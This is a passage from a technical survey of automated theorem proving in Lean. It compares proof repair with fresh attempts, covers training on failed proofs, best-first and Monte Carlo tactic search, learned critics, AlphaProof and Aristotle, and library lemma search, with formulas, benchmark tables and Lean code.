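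OProver discards its history, while AxProverBase gains a lot from keeping notes. Differences in training and in the number of rounds could explain this. OProver's model was trained on single revisions and uses the same format when it proves theorems. AxProverBase runs a general-purpose model for up to 50 rounds, so it has far more chances to repeat failed approaches.

### When to start again

Li and colleagues use a simple probability model to compare new attempts with repairs. Suppose a new attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, and a repair of a failed proof succeeds with probability r. Then n independent attempts solve the theorem with probability

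1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose the prover mixes the two. Before each attempt it picks at random, with equal chances, from the failed proofs so far and the option of starting again. The expected number of new attempts is then Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is less than 5 when n is 64. All the others are repairs, so the chance of success is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^Hₙ · (1 − r)^(n − Hₙ).

This is larger than the first expression exactly when r is greater than p. Repair is therefore the better use of the budget on theorems that the model rarely proves in a single attempt, provided its failed proofs are reasonably close to correct ones. On easier theorems, a new attempt is better.

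The results on miniF2F fit this, though the groups are small. Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 further and grouped the problems by how many attempts the original model had needed. Of the 26 problems that had taken 5 to 64 attempts, their version solved 20 with new attempts and 16 with continuous repair. Of the 38 that the original had failed to solve in 64 attempts, their version solved 4 with new attempts, 5 with continuous repair and 7 with the random mixture. Choosing with the value model instead of at random raised this to 10.

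The formula assumes that every failed proof of a theorem is equally repairable, and the experiment on Carleson's theorem shows that this is wrong. If some failed proofs are nearly impossible to repair, a prover needs a way to detect them. Liu and colleagues count rejected revisions to decide when to restart with a new proof. Restarting after a twelfth of the maximum number of rounds gave a pass rate of 48% on their validation problems, and waiting for a quarter gave 60%. Beyond that there was no clear trend, with 54% at a third and 60% at a half. Restarting too early seems to waste work, but the exact threshold above a quarter may not matter much. The new proofs themselves accounted for only 1.5% of the theorems solved, and were mainly useful as better starting points for more repair.

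h1 has no rule for restarting. The file stays, and the model can delete as much of it as it likes. What the harness does control is giving up. Its prompts tell the prover not to stop because a problem is open, and tell the reflection model not to endorse such a decision. On six open Erdős problems, with a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with these detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts also describe the tools and the rules for disproofs, so persistence may explain only part of the difference. How to divide a budget between one long attempt and several shorter ones is a separate question, since a long attempt can change its approach along the way.

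### Training models on failed proofs

Libraries such as Mathlib contain finished proofs but not the failed attempts that came before them, so a model trained on them sees few examples of repair. Wang and colleagues created such examples by damaging correct proofs. They started with 39,492 proofs that compiled and swapped a theorem for a similar one, swapped a tactic for a related one (`linarith` for `nlinarith`, for instance), or deleted one or more lines and had a language model fill them in. They kept only the versions that Lean rejected. The resulting dataset, APRIL, contains about 260,000 failed proofs, each paired with its error messages and a correct version.

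After training on APRIL, a general model with 4 billion parameters repaired 27.4% of failed proofs in one try, up from 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2, which has 32 billion parameters and was not trained on APRIL, repaired 26.8%. These figures don't show how many theorems either model would prove in a full loop of writing, checking and repairing proofs.

The breakdown by type of error makes the result less impressive. These are the repair rates for the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2:

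| How the error arose | Before training on APRIL | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Swapped tactic | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| One line written by a language model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines written by a language model | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the artificial swaps. Training made no clear difference on the lines that a language model filled in, which are closer to the mistakes a prover makes in practice. The 4-billion-parameter model did improve on those lines, but it started close to zero.

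Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a prover learns most from its own failures. They first trained Goedel-Prover-V2 on pairs of failed and correct proofs, with explanations by Claude of how to get from one to the other. The model then solved 47 PutnamBench problems, up from 46. Next they ran the repair loop on training problems and trained the model on the repairs that worked, and the number rose to 63. This second stage exposed the model to the errors it makes after several rounds of revision, which the initial pairs didn't contain. But on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, the score fell from 26.4% to 23.7%.

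OProver's developers also collect repairs from their prover's own runs. Of 1.07 million recorded runs, 164,000 needed at least one repair, and these supplied 280,000 training examples. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model solved 93.3% of miniF2F and 11.3% of PutnamBench with 32 attempts per problem. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai instead turn finished proofs into artificial dialogues with Lean that include mistakes and their corrections. They report that training on these dialogues improves the use of feedback.

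General-purpose models have made this kind of training less necessary. h1 uses them as they are, and its DeepSeek model solved 89% of PutnamBench with one attempt per problem. Specialized training still matters for anyone who needs a model small enough to run on their own hardware.

A prover's score on whole theorems depends on more than its ability to repair proofs, so two benchmarks test repair separately. *ProofRepairBench* has 127 difficult repair problems in Lean, each with an incorrect proof and an error message. *CAPRI* (2026) uses twelve tasks from Isabelle projects. Six are real failures from the projects' history, which avoids the problem with artificial errors. However, twelve tasks are too few to rank models.

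### Is it the feedback or the extra attempts?

A repair loop that runs for 50 rounds has 50 chances to get the proof right, so it would probably beat a single attempt even if the error messages were useless. A fair test compares the loop with a method that doesn't use error messages but has the same number of attempts or tokens.

Li and colleagues ran such a test on Goedel-Prover-V2 before any further training. The model had 64 attempts per problem, either all independent or in the random mixture of new proofs and repairs:

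| Benchmark | Independent attempts | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| ProofNet | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 14.7% | 25.6% |
| PutnamBench | 32 solved | 46 solved |

MathOlympiadBench is a set of 360 olympiad problems. As the probability model predicts, repair made no difference on miniF2F, where most problems can be solved in a few independent attempts, but helped a great deal on the harder sets.

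Additional training alone doesn't explain the gain from training on repairs. A version of the model trained on additional correct proofs, with no repairs, solved 28 PutnamBench problems in 64 independent attempts, slightly fewer than the original. The version trained on repairs solved 63.

The same number of attempts can cost different amounts, since a model repairing a proof also has to read the failed one. On PutnamBench, with 256 attempts per problem, the repair-trained version read 510 million input tokens, compared with 54 million for independent attempts by the original model. But it wrote 476 million output tokens instead of 925 million, because correcting a proof took less reasoning than starting again. Providers generally charge several times as much for output as for input, so repair was cheaper, and it solved 104 problems compared with 41.

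Requena and colleagues found similar results for general-purpose models. With twenty independent attempts, each model they tested solved only about 5% of their Putnam sample, and further attempts added little. With Claude Opus 4.5, writing proofs in sequence worked much better than writing the same number independently. The later proofs in a sequence had longer prompts, so the comparison matches the number of attempts but not the number of tokens.

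Deng and colleagues held time constant instead. Their prover builds a proof one tactic at a time. When Lean rejects a tactic, a second model, trained on APRIL, gets the proof state, the tactic and the error message, and suggests a replacement. With eight candidate tactics at each state, allowing one repair per tactic increased the share of theorems solved by 0.6 percentage points at 100 seconds per theorem and 2.8 points at 600 seconds. With only about 50 seconds, the time spent on repairs made some proofs miss the time limit. The repair model is much larger than the model that proposes the tactics, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

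With its automatic tactics turned off, Liu and colleagues' system proved 60.7% of theorems from seven Lean projects, using an average of 21 model calls. The two models it combines proved 49.8% and 51.7% on their own, with 32 calls each. Part of the system's advantage comes from combining models that fail on different theorems. Pooling independent attempts from both models, without repair, also beat either model alone, but its success rate levelled off as the number of calls grew, while the version with repair kept improving.

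These tests make it unlikely that extra attempts explain repair's advantage on difficult problems. They are weaker evidence about which part of the feedback helps, because a repairing model sees both its failed proof and Lean's messages. Showing the model its failed proof without the messages would separate their effects. The closest evidence is the AutoformBench experiment, in which models that couldn't run Lean solved almost nothing.

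### Errors that repair rarely fixes

Two of the experiments recorded how often repair removed each kind of error. Deng and colleagues counted a success when one repair turned a rejected tactic into one that Lean accepted. Li and colleagues counted how often an error disappeared in the next version of a whole proof, and looked only at miniF2F problems that the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The rates are therefore comparable within a column but not across the table:

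| Error | Single tactics (Deng and colleagues) | Whole proofs, hard problems (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification made no progress | 14.6% | – |
| Unknown identifier | 5.4% | 1.38% |
| Failed to synthesize an instance | 2.0% | 4.04% |
| Type mismatch | 1.8% | 0.81% |
| Unsolved goals | 0.8% (with timeouts) | 0.34% |
| `linarith` found no contradiction | – | 0.07% |

An instance is a fact that Lean looks up automatically, such as that the real numbers have an ordering. Failed lookups were the most repairable common error in one experiment and among the least repairable in the other, so a fixed list of errors worth repairing wouldn't transfer well between provers. The low repair rates for unsolved goals and `linarith` are easier to explain. These errors often mean that the argument has a gap, and on a hard problem the model may not know how to fill it. The same `linarith` error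 that took two revisions to fix in the running example almost never went away on these problems.

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the first repair of a tactic accounted for 84 to 96% of the benefit of three repairs. If a small model can't fix a tactic on the first try, it probably can't fix it at all. This doesn't apply to h1, where a stronger model can search the library, test ideas and change other parts of the proof between failures.

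A model with no record of earlier rounds may repeat an approach that has already failed, and keeping notes helps prevent this. A model that doesn't know the right lemma may invent one name after another until it can look the lemma up. In AxProverBase, memory and search tools together cut errors in names by 53% and syntax errors by 26%.

The hardest failure to detect is a reasonable-looking repair of a plan that can't work. Suppose the model in the running example had kept the term-by-term step and was now trying to prove a·b ≤ a². It tries `linarith`, then `nlinarith`, then `nlinarith` with the squares that worked before, and then with other squares. Each attempt fails with an error message like the one it would get for a true inequality with a missing hint, so each revision is reasonable. The mistake is one step earlier, in a line that Lean accepted. To fix it, the model has to check whether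 the goal is true, for example by trying a few numbers, and then delete a part of the proof that has no errors.

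## Searching for a proof tactic by tactic

A repair loop has trouble with a wrong step that Lean accepted, such as the term-by-term comparison in the running example, because no error message points to it. Tactic search keeps every proof state it reaches, so if progress stalls after a step, the search can return to the state before that step and try another tactic.

Retrying single steps also saves a lot of attempts. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics and the model writes the right one half the time at each step. A complete proof written in one go then succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. If a search instead tries K tactics at each of L steps, and the model writes the right tactic for step t with probability p(t), it finds the proof with probability

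[1 − (1 − p(1))ᴷ] · [1 − (1 − p(2))ᴷ] · … · [1 − (1 − p(L))ᴷ].

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, use this formula to train models for search. With four tries at each of the ten steps, 40 tactics in total, the formula gives a 52% chance of success, compared with 0.4% for four complete proofs, which also use 40 tactics. But the formula assumes that the search can distinguish the right tactic from the wrong ones. Lean accepts many tactics that don't lead to a proof, and most of the design of a tactic search concerns how to handle them.

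### The search tree

The root of the tree is the initial proof state. A language model proposes tactics for it, and the checker runs each one. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, define the checker as a function that takes a state and a tactic and returns a new state with open goals, a finished proof or an error. An accepted tactic becomes an edge to a new state, and a rejected one adds nothing to the tree. Three tactics from the earlier sections give this tree for the running example:

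```text
⊢ a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2
├─ linarith                      error, no edge
├─ refine add_le_add ...         three new goals:
│                                a*b ≤ a^2,  b*c ≤ b^2,  c*a ≤ c^2
└─ nlinarith [three squares]     no goals left, proved
```

A goal is an OR node because the prover needs only one of the available tactics to work. A tactic that opens several goals is an AND node, since the prover has to prove all of them. Induction on the natural numbers, for example, requires proofs of both the case for zero and the step from n to n + 1.

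Some provers, including BFS-Prover, treat the whole proof state as one node, however many goals it contains. Giving each goal its own node can save a lot of work. If a search reaches ten intermediate forms of one goal and ten of another, it stores 20 goals instead of up to 100 combined states. The search can also start with the goal that looks most doubtful, whereas one that takes the goals in order may spend hours on the first before showing that the second is false.

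Goals that share an unknown, such as 2 ≤ z and z ≤ 5, can't be separated so easily, because solving one can make the other impossible. *Aristotle* splits a state into separate goals only if none of them contains such an unknown. In *Nazrin*, Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026) count how many goals depend on each other at once and prefer tactics that keep this number low.

### Best-first search

A language model assigns a probability to each tactic it writes. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and the likelier the tactic, the closer to zero it is. Adding the logarithms along a path gives the log-probability that the model would have written those tactics one after another. Best-first search uses this sum to choose the next state:

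1. Put the initial state in a queue with score 0.
2. Take the state with the highest score out of the queue.
3. Have the model write several tactics for it.
4. Run each tactic in Lean and discard the ones that fail. If one leaves no goals, the path to it is a proof, and the search stops.
5. Add the other new states to the queue with their scores, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), the paper on GPT-f, uses almost exactly this method and notes that it is biased towards breadth. Each further tactic lowers the sum, so the search tends to try many short paths before it continues a long one.

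Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, counter this by dividing the sum by a power of the path's length. (BFS stands for best-first search here, although the same letters often mean breadth-first.) For a state reached after L tactics, where the model chose tactic aₜ in state sₜ, the score is

score = [log p(a₀ | s₀) + log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1})] / L^α.

With α = 0 this is the plain sum, and with α = 1 it is the average per step. Compare a path of one tactic with log-probability −1.0 and a path of three tactics at −0.5 each:

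| α | One step at −1.0 | Three steps at −0.5 | Expanded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | the short path |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.87 | the long path |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | the long path |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.17 | the long path |

The order changes at α ≈ 0.37. The plain sum puts the longer path second even though the model's confidence was higher at every step of it. Xin, Xi and colleagues let α vary between 0 and 1 and used 0.5 in their main test. Their successor system, BFS-Prover-V2, sets α to 2. At that value, a path's score rises with each added step of the same confidence (six steps at −0.5 give a score of −0.08), so the search keeps going down one path until the model's confidence drops sharply.

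Log-probabilities are also biased against long tactics. The `nlinarith` call that proves the running example contains three hints and many more tokens than plain `linarith`, so it will usually get a lower probability even when the model favors the right approach. *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) therefore averages over the tokens of a tactic when ranking states by the model's confidence. *Aristotle* addresses a different bias, which arises when a model can write the same step in several ways and each version gets only part of the probability. It instead merges sampled tactics that have the same effect and counts how often each step appears.

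### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search expands each state once. If the model doesn't happen to write the needed tactic at that moment, the search never returns for it. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, can come back to a state as often as the results justify. Each round has four stages:

- **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows tactics it has already tried until it reaches a state to expand.
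- **Expansion.** The model writes tactics for that state, Lean runs them, and the accepted ones create new states.
- **Value estimate.** The search estimates how likely the new states are to lead to a proof.
- **Backup.** It adds the estimate to the records of every tactic on the path back to the root.

Selection has to balance tactics that have done well against tactics the search has barely tried. A standard rule picks the tactic with the highest value of

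W/N + √(2 · ln(M) / N),

where N is the number of times the search has chosen this tactic, W is the total of the values it got back, and M is the number of choices made at this state altogether. Suppose one tactic has an average value of 0.5 after eight tries and another has 0.4 after two. Their scores are 1.26 and 1.92, so the search picks the second, which it knows less about. As the tries add up, the square root shrinks and the averages decide.

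In the original method for games, the program estimated how good a position was by playing random moves to the end and recording who won. This hardly works for proofs because a random sequence of tactics almost never finishes one. Xin, Xi and colleagues note that it never reaches a clear loss either, since an attempt can go on indefinitely. Provers therefore use a trained model or some other signal to make the estimate.

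The backup also has to account for AND nodes. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) does this by multiplying the values of a tactic's goals. Its search goes down into all the goals of a chosen tactic in the same round. In the paper's worked example, a tactic leaves two goals. The first depends on one solved goal, with value 1, and one unsolved goal, with an estimated value of 0.1, so its value is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second has a value of 0.4. The tactic therefore gets 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. It scored 0.5 on its only earlier try, so its average falls to 0.27.

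Multiplying treats the goals as independent, but goals from the same theorem are often hard for the same reason. Aristotle handles the AND nodes more like a two-player game. It chooses the tactic with the best optimistic estimate, then works on the resulting goal with the worst pessimistic estimate, so it spends no time on the easy goals if the hardest one fails.

A language model can always write another tactic, unlike a Go program, which can list every legal move, so the search needs a rule for when to ask for more. Progressive widening lets the number of tactics at a state grow slowly with the number of visits. If the limit is twice the square root of the visits, a state can have two tactics after its first visit and twenty after its hundredth. Aristotle samples its tactics this way. HunyuanProver's version of Monte Carlo search gives more tactics to a state when the estimated values below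 it differ sharply from its own. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) gives each state an imaginary extra child that stands for expanding the state again, and the selection rule compares it with the real children.

### What a learned value function adds

A tactic's probability reflects how typical the step is of the model's training data. It doesn't directly measure whether the remaining goals can be proved. A value function, often called a critic, is a model trained to estimate whether they can.

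GPT-f's developers collected the goals that the prover's earlier searches had visited, labelled each by whether the search had eventually proved it, and trained a model to predict the label. When a tactic produced several goals, they multiplied the predictions for those goals. The search then became less breadth-first and concentrated on the goals the model rated highly.

The weak point is the label. A goal that a search left unproved may be false, or the search may simply have run out of budget. Lample and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their version, a goal that the search had visited often without settling it got a graded target based on the estimates below it, and only goals where every tactic had failed got zero. They compared this with GPT-f's labels, which give zero to everything unproved, and with no critic at all:

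| Critic | Metamath test theorems | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Zero for every unproved goal | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| Graded targets | 57.4% | 78.1% |

Equations is a simplified environment for proving identities and inequalities, built for such experiments. In it, search with the critic trained on crude labels did worse than search with no critic. The critic had learned to underrate goals that only needed more work.

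Li, Du and colleagues' critic predicts the number of steps left until the proof is complete. An exact number is hard to predict, so the critic first chooses between the lower and upper half of the range from 1 to 64, then does the same within the chosen half, and so on. Guiding best-first search with this critic instead of tactic probabilities raised HunyuanProver's score on miniF2F from 64.8% to 68.4% with the same budget. The prover found more long proofs, although its proofs of some of the easiest theorems became longer.

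They also tried Monte Carlo search with another critic. An earlier version of their prover solved 66.4% of problems that way, 65.6% with best-first search and the distance critic, and 62.7% with best-first search and no critic. The two searches that used a critic differed by only two problems out of 244, so the critic probably accounts for most of the improvement. But they used different critics, so we can't separate the effect of the critic from that of the search method.

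Xin, Xi and colleagues point out that using a critic to evaluate every state roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they chose to run more searches instead. A critic can also misdirect a whole search. The three goals after the term-by-term step are short inequalities, which are usually easy, so a critic might well rate them highly. Li, Du and colleagues warn that best-first search depends on the critic's score alone, so errors in that score misdirect the search. Monte Carlo search can recover from some of these errors because repeated poor results lower a tactic's average, but if the critic also overrates the states further down, those averages are wrong as well.

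### Budgets and results

The table groups the main systems by the kind of problem they were tested on. For best-first search, the budget is the number of separate searches, times the number of states each search expands, times the number of tactics per state.

| System | Search | Budget per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, 2020 | best-first | 32 × 256 × 32 | 56.2% of Metamath test theorems |
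| HyperTree Proof Search, 2022 | Monte Carlo | 64 searches | 41.0% of miniF2F |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 2024 | Monte Carlo | 32 searches × 6,400 proof completions | 63.5% of miniF2F |
| HunyuanProver, 2024 | best-first, with critic | 600 × 400 × 8 | 68.4% of miniF2F |
| BFS-Prover, early 2025 | best-first | 2,048 × 600 × 2 | 70.8% of miniF2F |
| BFS-Prover-V2, late 2025 | best-first | several runs pooled | 86.1% of miniF2F |
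| AlphaProof, 2024 | AlphaZero-style | up to three days | 3 of 6 olympiad problems |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Monte Carlo, on a graph | many parallel runs | 5 of 6 olympiad problems |

Even when limited to 4 searches of 128 expansions each, testing a 700-million-parameter GPT-f model on about a thousand theorems took around 1,000 GPU hours. HyperTree Proof Search did better on the same Metamath library. It proved 61.2% of the test theorems with a model trained only on human proofs, and 72.4% after further training on its own searches. It also found long proofs, including a 117-step proof of a trigonometric identity in the Equations environment.

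*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* combines search with whole-proof generation. The model writes the rest of the proof from a chosen state, Lean finds the first error, and the program cuts the proof off there. Every tactic before the cut becomes a node in the search tree. The next round starts from one of the nodes, with its proof state inserted as a comment in the code. A single model call can therefore add a chain of states to the tree.

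The system has no critic. A round earns a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new state to the tree and 0 otherwise, and recent rounds count more than old ones. This steers the search away from places where it has stopped finding anything new. The reward doesn't measure progress towards a proof, so the term-by-term step would earn the same reward as a useful one.

BFS-Prover showed that plain best-first search could beat all of these on miniF2F if the model was good enough. Its developers trained the model over ten rounds on the proofs it found, and then on pairs of tactics for the same state, one from a successful proof and one that Lean had rejected. Training on pairs raised the score at the full budget only from 70.4% to 70.8%. BFS-Prover's score weakens the case for complex search methods, but it doesn't show that best-first search is better, because the competing systems used different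 models and training data.

BFS-Prover gained little from more searching. Raising the number of searches per theorem from 64 to 2,048 increased its score from 65.0% to 70.8%, a little over one percentage point per doubling. Pooling runs with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1 brought the score to 73.0%.

Better training raised scores much more. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that the 7-billion-parameter BFS-Prover-V2 scored 82.4%, compared with 73.0% for the first version at the same size. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.1%. Each round of training involved about ten million tree searches.

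### Training during the search: AlphaProof and Aristotle

AlphaProof applies the methods of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, to proofs in Lean. A language model proposes steps, a search tries to prove or disprove each statement, and the model learns from the proofs the search finds. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system trained on millions of formal problems in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

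It then kept training during the contest. For a problem it couldn't solve, the system generated variations, searched for proofs of those, trained on the proofs it found, and repeated this until it had fully solved the original. The running example shows why this can help. Setting c equal to b turns the inequality into 2ab + b² ≤ a² + 2b², which is true because (a − b)² is never negative. A prover that finds this proof and trains on it becomes more likely to suggest squares of differences for the full problem, which needs three of them.

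AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind reports the time taken but not the number of search steps. AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The separate geometry system solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. The full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's announcement of the article (2025), the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

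Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, one of them with a geometry solver that works outside Lean. Its search uses a model with over 200 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in HunyuanProver and the first BFS-Prover. The model reasons for a variable length of time before each step, and a single step can contain several tactics and comments. The model can read these comments later in the proof, when its earlier reasoning is no longer available.

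Aristotle also trains while it works on a problem, but on different material. It attempts the problem and a set of lemmas written for that problem, retrains the model on the search records, and tries again. Before the contest, Harmonic found that this retraining solved difficult problems the original model had missed with the same search budget. *Aristotle* gives no exact budget for the olympiad run, so the system's efficiency is hard to compare with that of the others. Copying the method requires hardware to train the model during a proof and access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

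### Where the budget goes

Much of a search is repeated work. In the running example, `rw [mul_comm a b]` and `rw [mul_comm a]` both change a·b into b·a and leave the same state. GPT-f discards tactics with identical text, which wouldn't catch this pair. HunyuanProver compares the printed states, and Aristotle compares the expressions in the goals and hypotheses along with the variable names. When two paths lead to the same state, Aristotle merges them, so its tree becomes a graph and what it learns about that state applies to both paths.

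Loops are a special case of duplication. After `rw [mul_comm a b]`, the tactic `rw [mul_comm b a]` changes the product back, and Lean accepts both however many times the model repeats them. Merging identical states catches these loops. Strong length normalization makes merging more important, because when the search ranks paths by their average score, the model can repeat a cycle of confident steps without lowering that score. Aristotle also gives the model the tactics that led to the current state. Harmonic found that this history reduced circular paths, even though the state alone in principle contains everything needed for the rest of the proof.

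Unprovable states are harder to detect. Best-first search can keep producing new valid states from the three goals left by the term-by-term step until the budget runs out. Aristotle can try to prove either a single goal or its negation. Disproving a·b ≤ a² removes that goal and the tactic that produced it, since the tactic needed all three goals to be proved. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on chapters of the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples. However, every attempted disproof uses budget that could have gone to the proof.

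Ousherovitch and Tewari estimate how much such detours cost. Suppose a proof needs L tactics, the search can afford N, and each wrong tactic uses up κ tries before the search gets back to the right path. The search then does about as well as one with only

L + (N − L)/κ

tries in which every wrong tactic fails immediately. For a proof of ten steps, a budget of 256 and detours of ten tries each, that leaves 34. Real detours vary in length, and some never end, but the example shows why a tactic that Lean rejects at once does less damage than a valid one that leads nowhere.

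Calling the proof checker so often also takes a lot of computing time. BFS-Prover's main test allowed up to 2.46 million tactics for a single theorem. If Lean took a tenth of a second for each, checking them one at a time would take 68 hours. BFS-Prover's developers ran 96 searches at once on each machine, which had 128 CPU cores and eight GPUs. For training in Lean, Lample and colleagues used 200 provers with 48 CPU cores each. The need for so many calls also limits the size of the model, since a larger one writes better tactics but explores fewer states in the same time.

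### Tactic search in 2026

Until 2025, neither tactic search nor whole-proof generation led the benchmarks for long. *Aristotle* describes the lead as alternating between them over two years. At the 2025 olympiad, Aristotle reached the gold-medal level, as did ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes a complete proof and refines it with Lean's feedback.

By then, refinement systems were already scoring higher on miniF2F than tactic-by-tactic search. Xin, Zheng and colleagues list Seed-Prover at 99.6% and Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction at 92.6%, compared with 86.1% for their own BFS-Prover-V2, which reached 95.1% only after they added Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to divide each theorem into smaller goals. h1, which has no search tree, later did far better than AlphaProof on the Formal Conjectures sample, although part of the difference probably comes from h1's much newer model.

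Several changes probably contributed. Tactic search used to have a clear advantage in information because the model saw the exact goals after every step, while a whole-proof generator couldn't see them as it wrote. Xin, Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a competition problem that asks for a proof that f(84) = 997, where f(n) = n − 3 if n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) if n < 1000. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with one simplification tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, needed over 2,000 lines of calculation. But a general agent can now look up the goals at any point in its file and test a tactic before committing to it.

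The agent can also change direction more freely. It can rewrite an intermediate claim, introduce a definition or move a lemma, none of which is a natural step in a tree of tactics. It can also keep track of the overall argument, while a tactic generator given only the current state has no record of why the proof reached that state. Aristotle compensates by also giving its generator the history, the comments and, where one exists, an informal proof. Simon and colleagues propose giving the tactic generator a plan in ordinary language at several levels of detail, but have not yet tested this.

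General-purpose models are expensive per call and produce long reasoning, so they suit a few hundred calls, as in h1's Putnam runs, far better than a few million. A builder can switch to a better general-purpose model as soon as it appears, whereas a new tactic generator has to be trained first.

Tactic search is still useful where the goals are small or the hardware is modest. Aniva and colleagues built Nazrin, a Lean automation tool that people can train and run on consumer hardware. It uses a small graph network instead of a language model and chooses from a short list of basic tactics instead of an unlimited set. Each tactic has only finitely many possible arguments at any proof state, and together the tactics can prove anything provable in Lean. The list leaves out powerful tactics such as `nlinarith`, so Nazrin may need many basic steps for a proof that one call to such a tactic would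 finish.

Research on the method continued in 2026 with Deng and colleagues' prover, which repairs individual tactics, and Ousherovitch and Tewari's work on training. Ordinary training gives every step of a known proof equal weight. When a search makes several tries per state, this wastes training on tactics the model already writes often, since one of the tries will almost certainly produce them. Ousherovitch and Tewari gave more weight to unlikely steps, which raised the share of theorems proved under all six search strategies they tested. The improvement was larger with 256 expansions than with 16.

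A full search tree is probably the wrong starting point for a prover built around a strong general model. A small search can still help once an outline has reduced a theorem to short, independent goals. A tactic generator that uses less compute than the general model can try to close these goals in parallel, leaving the general model only the ones that remain.

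## Finding lemmas in the library

To use a library lemma, a prover needs its exact name. Mathlib has more than 400,000 theorems and definitions in roughly 10,000 files, according to *Lean Finder V2* (2026). Models can reliably reproduce only part of it. A model may output a plausible name that doesn't exist, like `sq_nonnegative` in the running example, or use one from an older release. It may also prove a lemma that is already in the library. Lean accepts the duplicate, so no error message shows that the work was unnecessary.

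Requena and colleagues sorted AxProverBase's failed proofs by their first error. That error was an unknown name in 13% of failures when Claude Opus 4.5 was given only its previous attempt and the feedback on it, and in 7% with the full system, which adds notes and search tools. The share of unsolved goals rose from 27% to 36%, but only because there were fewer errors of other kinds. These figures don't separate the effect of search from that of the notes.

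A model with access to search can still rely on outdated knowledge. In AxProverBase, the Gemini 3 models wrote many invalid imports, some of them from older Lean and Mathlib releases, even though the prompt gave the right versions.

A guessed name can also belong to a real lemma that states something else. A worked example in the prompt that Moalla and colleagues wrote for h1 treats `Nat.add_succ` as a mistake for `Nat.succ_add`. Lean has both lemmas, but the first is about n + (m + 1) and the second is about (n + 1) + m.

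### Searching by name, pattern or meaning

The running example has a second proof. For any two real numbers, 2ab ≤ a² + b². Adding this inequality for the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) and halving the result gives the theorem. A model that doesn't know whether Mathlib has the two-variable inequality can prove it on the spot:

```lean
  have h : ∀ x y : ℝ, 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
    intro x y
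    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
  linarith [h a b, h b c, h c a]
```

Mathlib does have it, under the name `two_mul_le_add_sq`, so the first three lines are unnecessary:

```lean
  linarith [two_mul_le_add_sq a b, two_mul_le_add_sq b c,
    two_mul_le_add_sq c a]
```

The tactic `linarith` failed at the first attempt but now works because only addition and halving remain. Using the library lemma saves little work here, but when a lemma takes fifty lines to prove, finding it in the library can determine whether the prover finishes within its budget.

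The simplest way to find this lemma is text search. Mathlib's names usually spell out the statement from left to right, here "two mul", "le" (less than or equal) and "add sq", so a model that can't recall the full name can search for `two_mul_le`. The text search in h1 scans Mathlib's source files and returns up to 50 matching lines. It can include the lines around each match, which show how existing proofs use the lemma. Text search works only if the model's query matches a string in the source.

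Loogle searches by the shape of a statement as well as by name. In the pattern `2 * ?a * ?b ≤ ?a ^ 2 + ?b ^ 2`, each question mark introduces a variable that can stand for any expression. This works well when the exact statement is available, for instance because Lean has just printed the goal. But the pattern has to match the way Mathlib writes the statement. The pattern `2 * (?a * ?b) ≤ ?a ^ 2 + ?b ^ 2` is mathematically equivalent but groups the product differently, so it misses the lemma that the first pattern finds.

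Embedding search accepts a description in words, such as "twice a product is at most the sum of the squares". A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The engine computes a vector d for every lemma in advance. For a query with vector q, it ranks the lemmas by cosine similarity,

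cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

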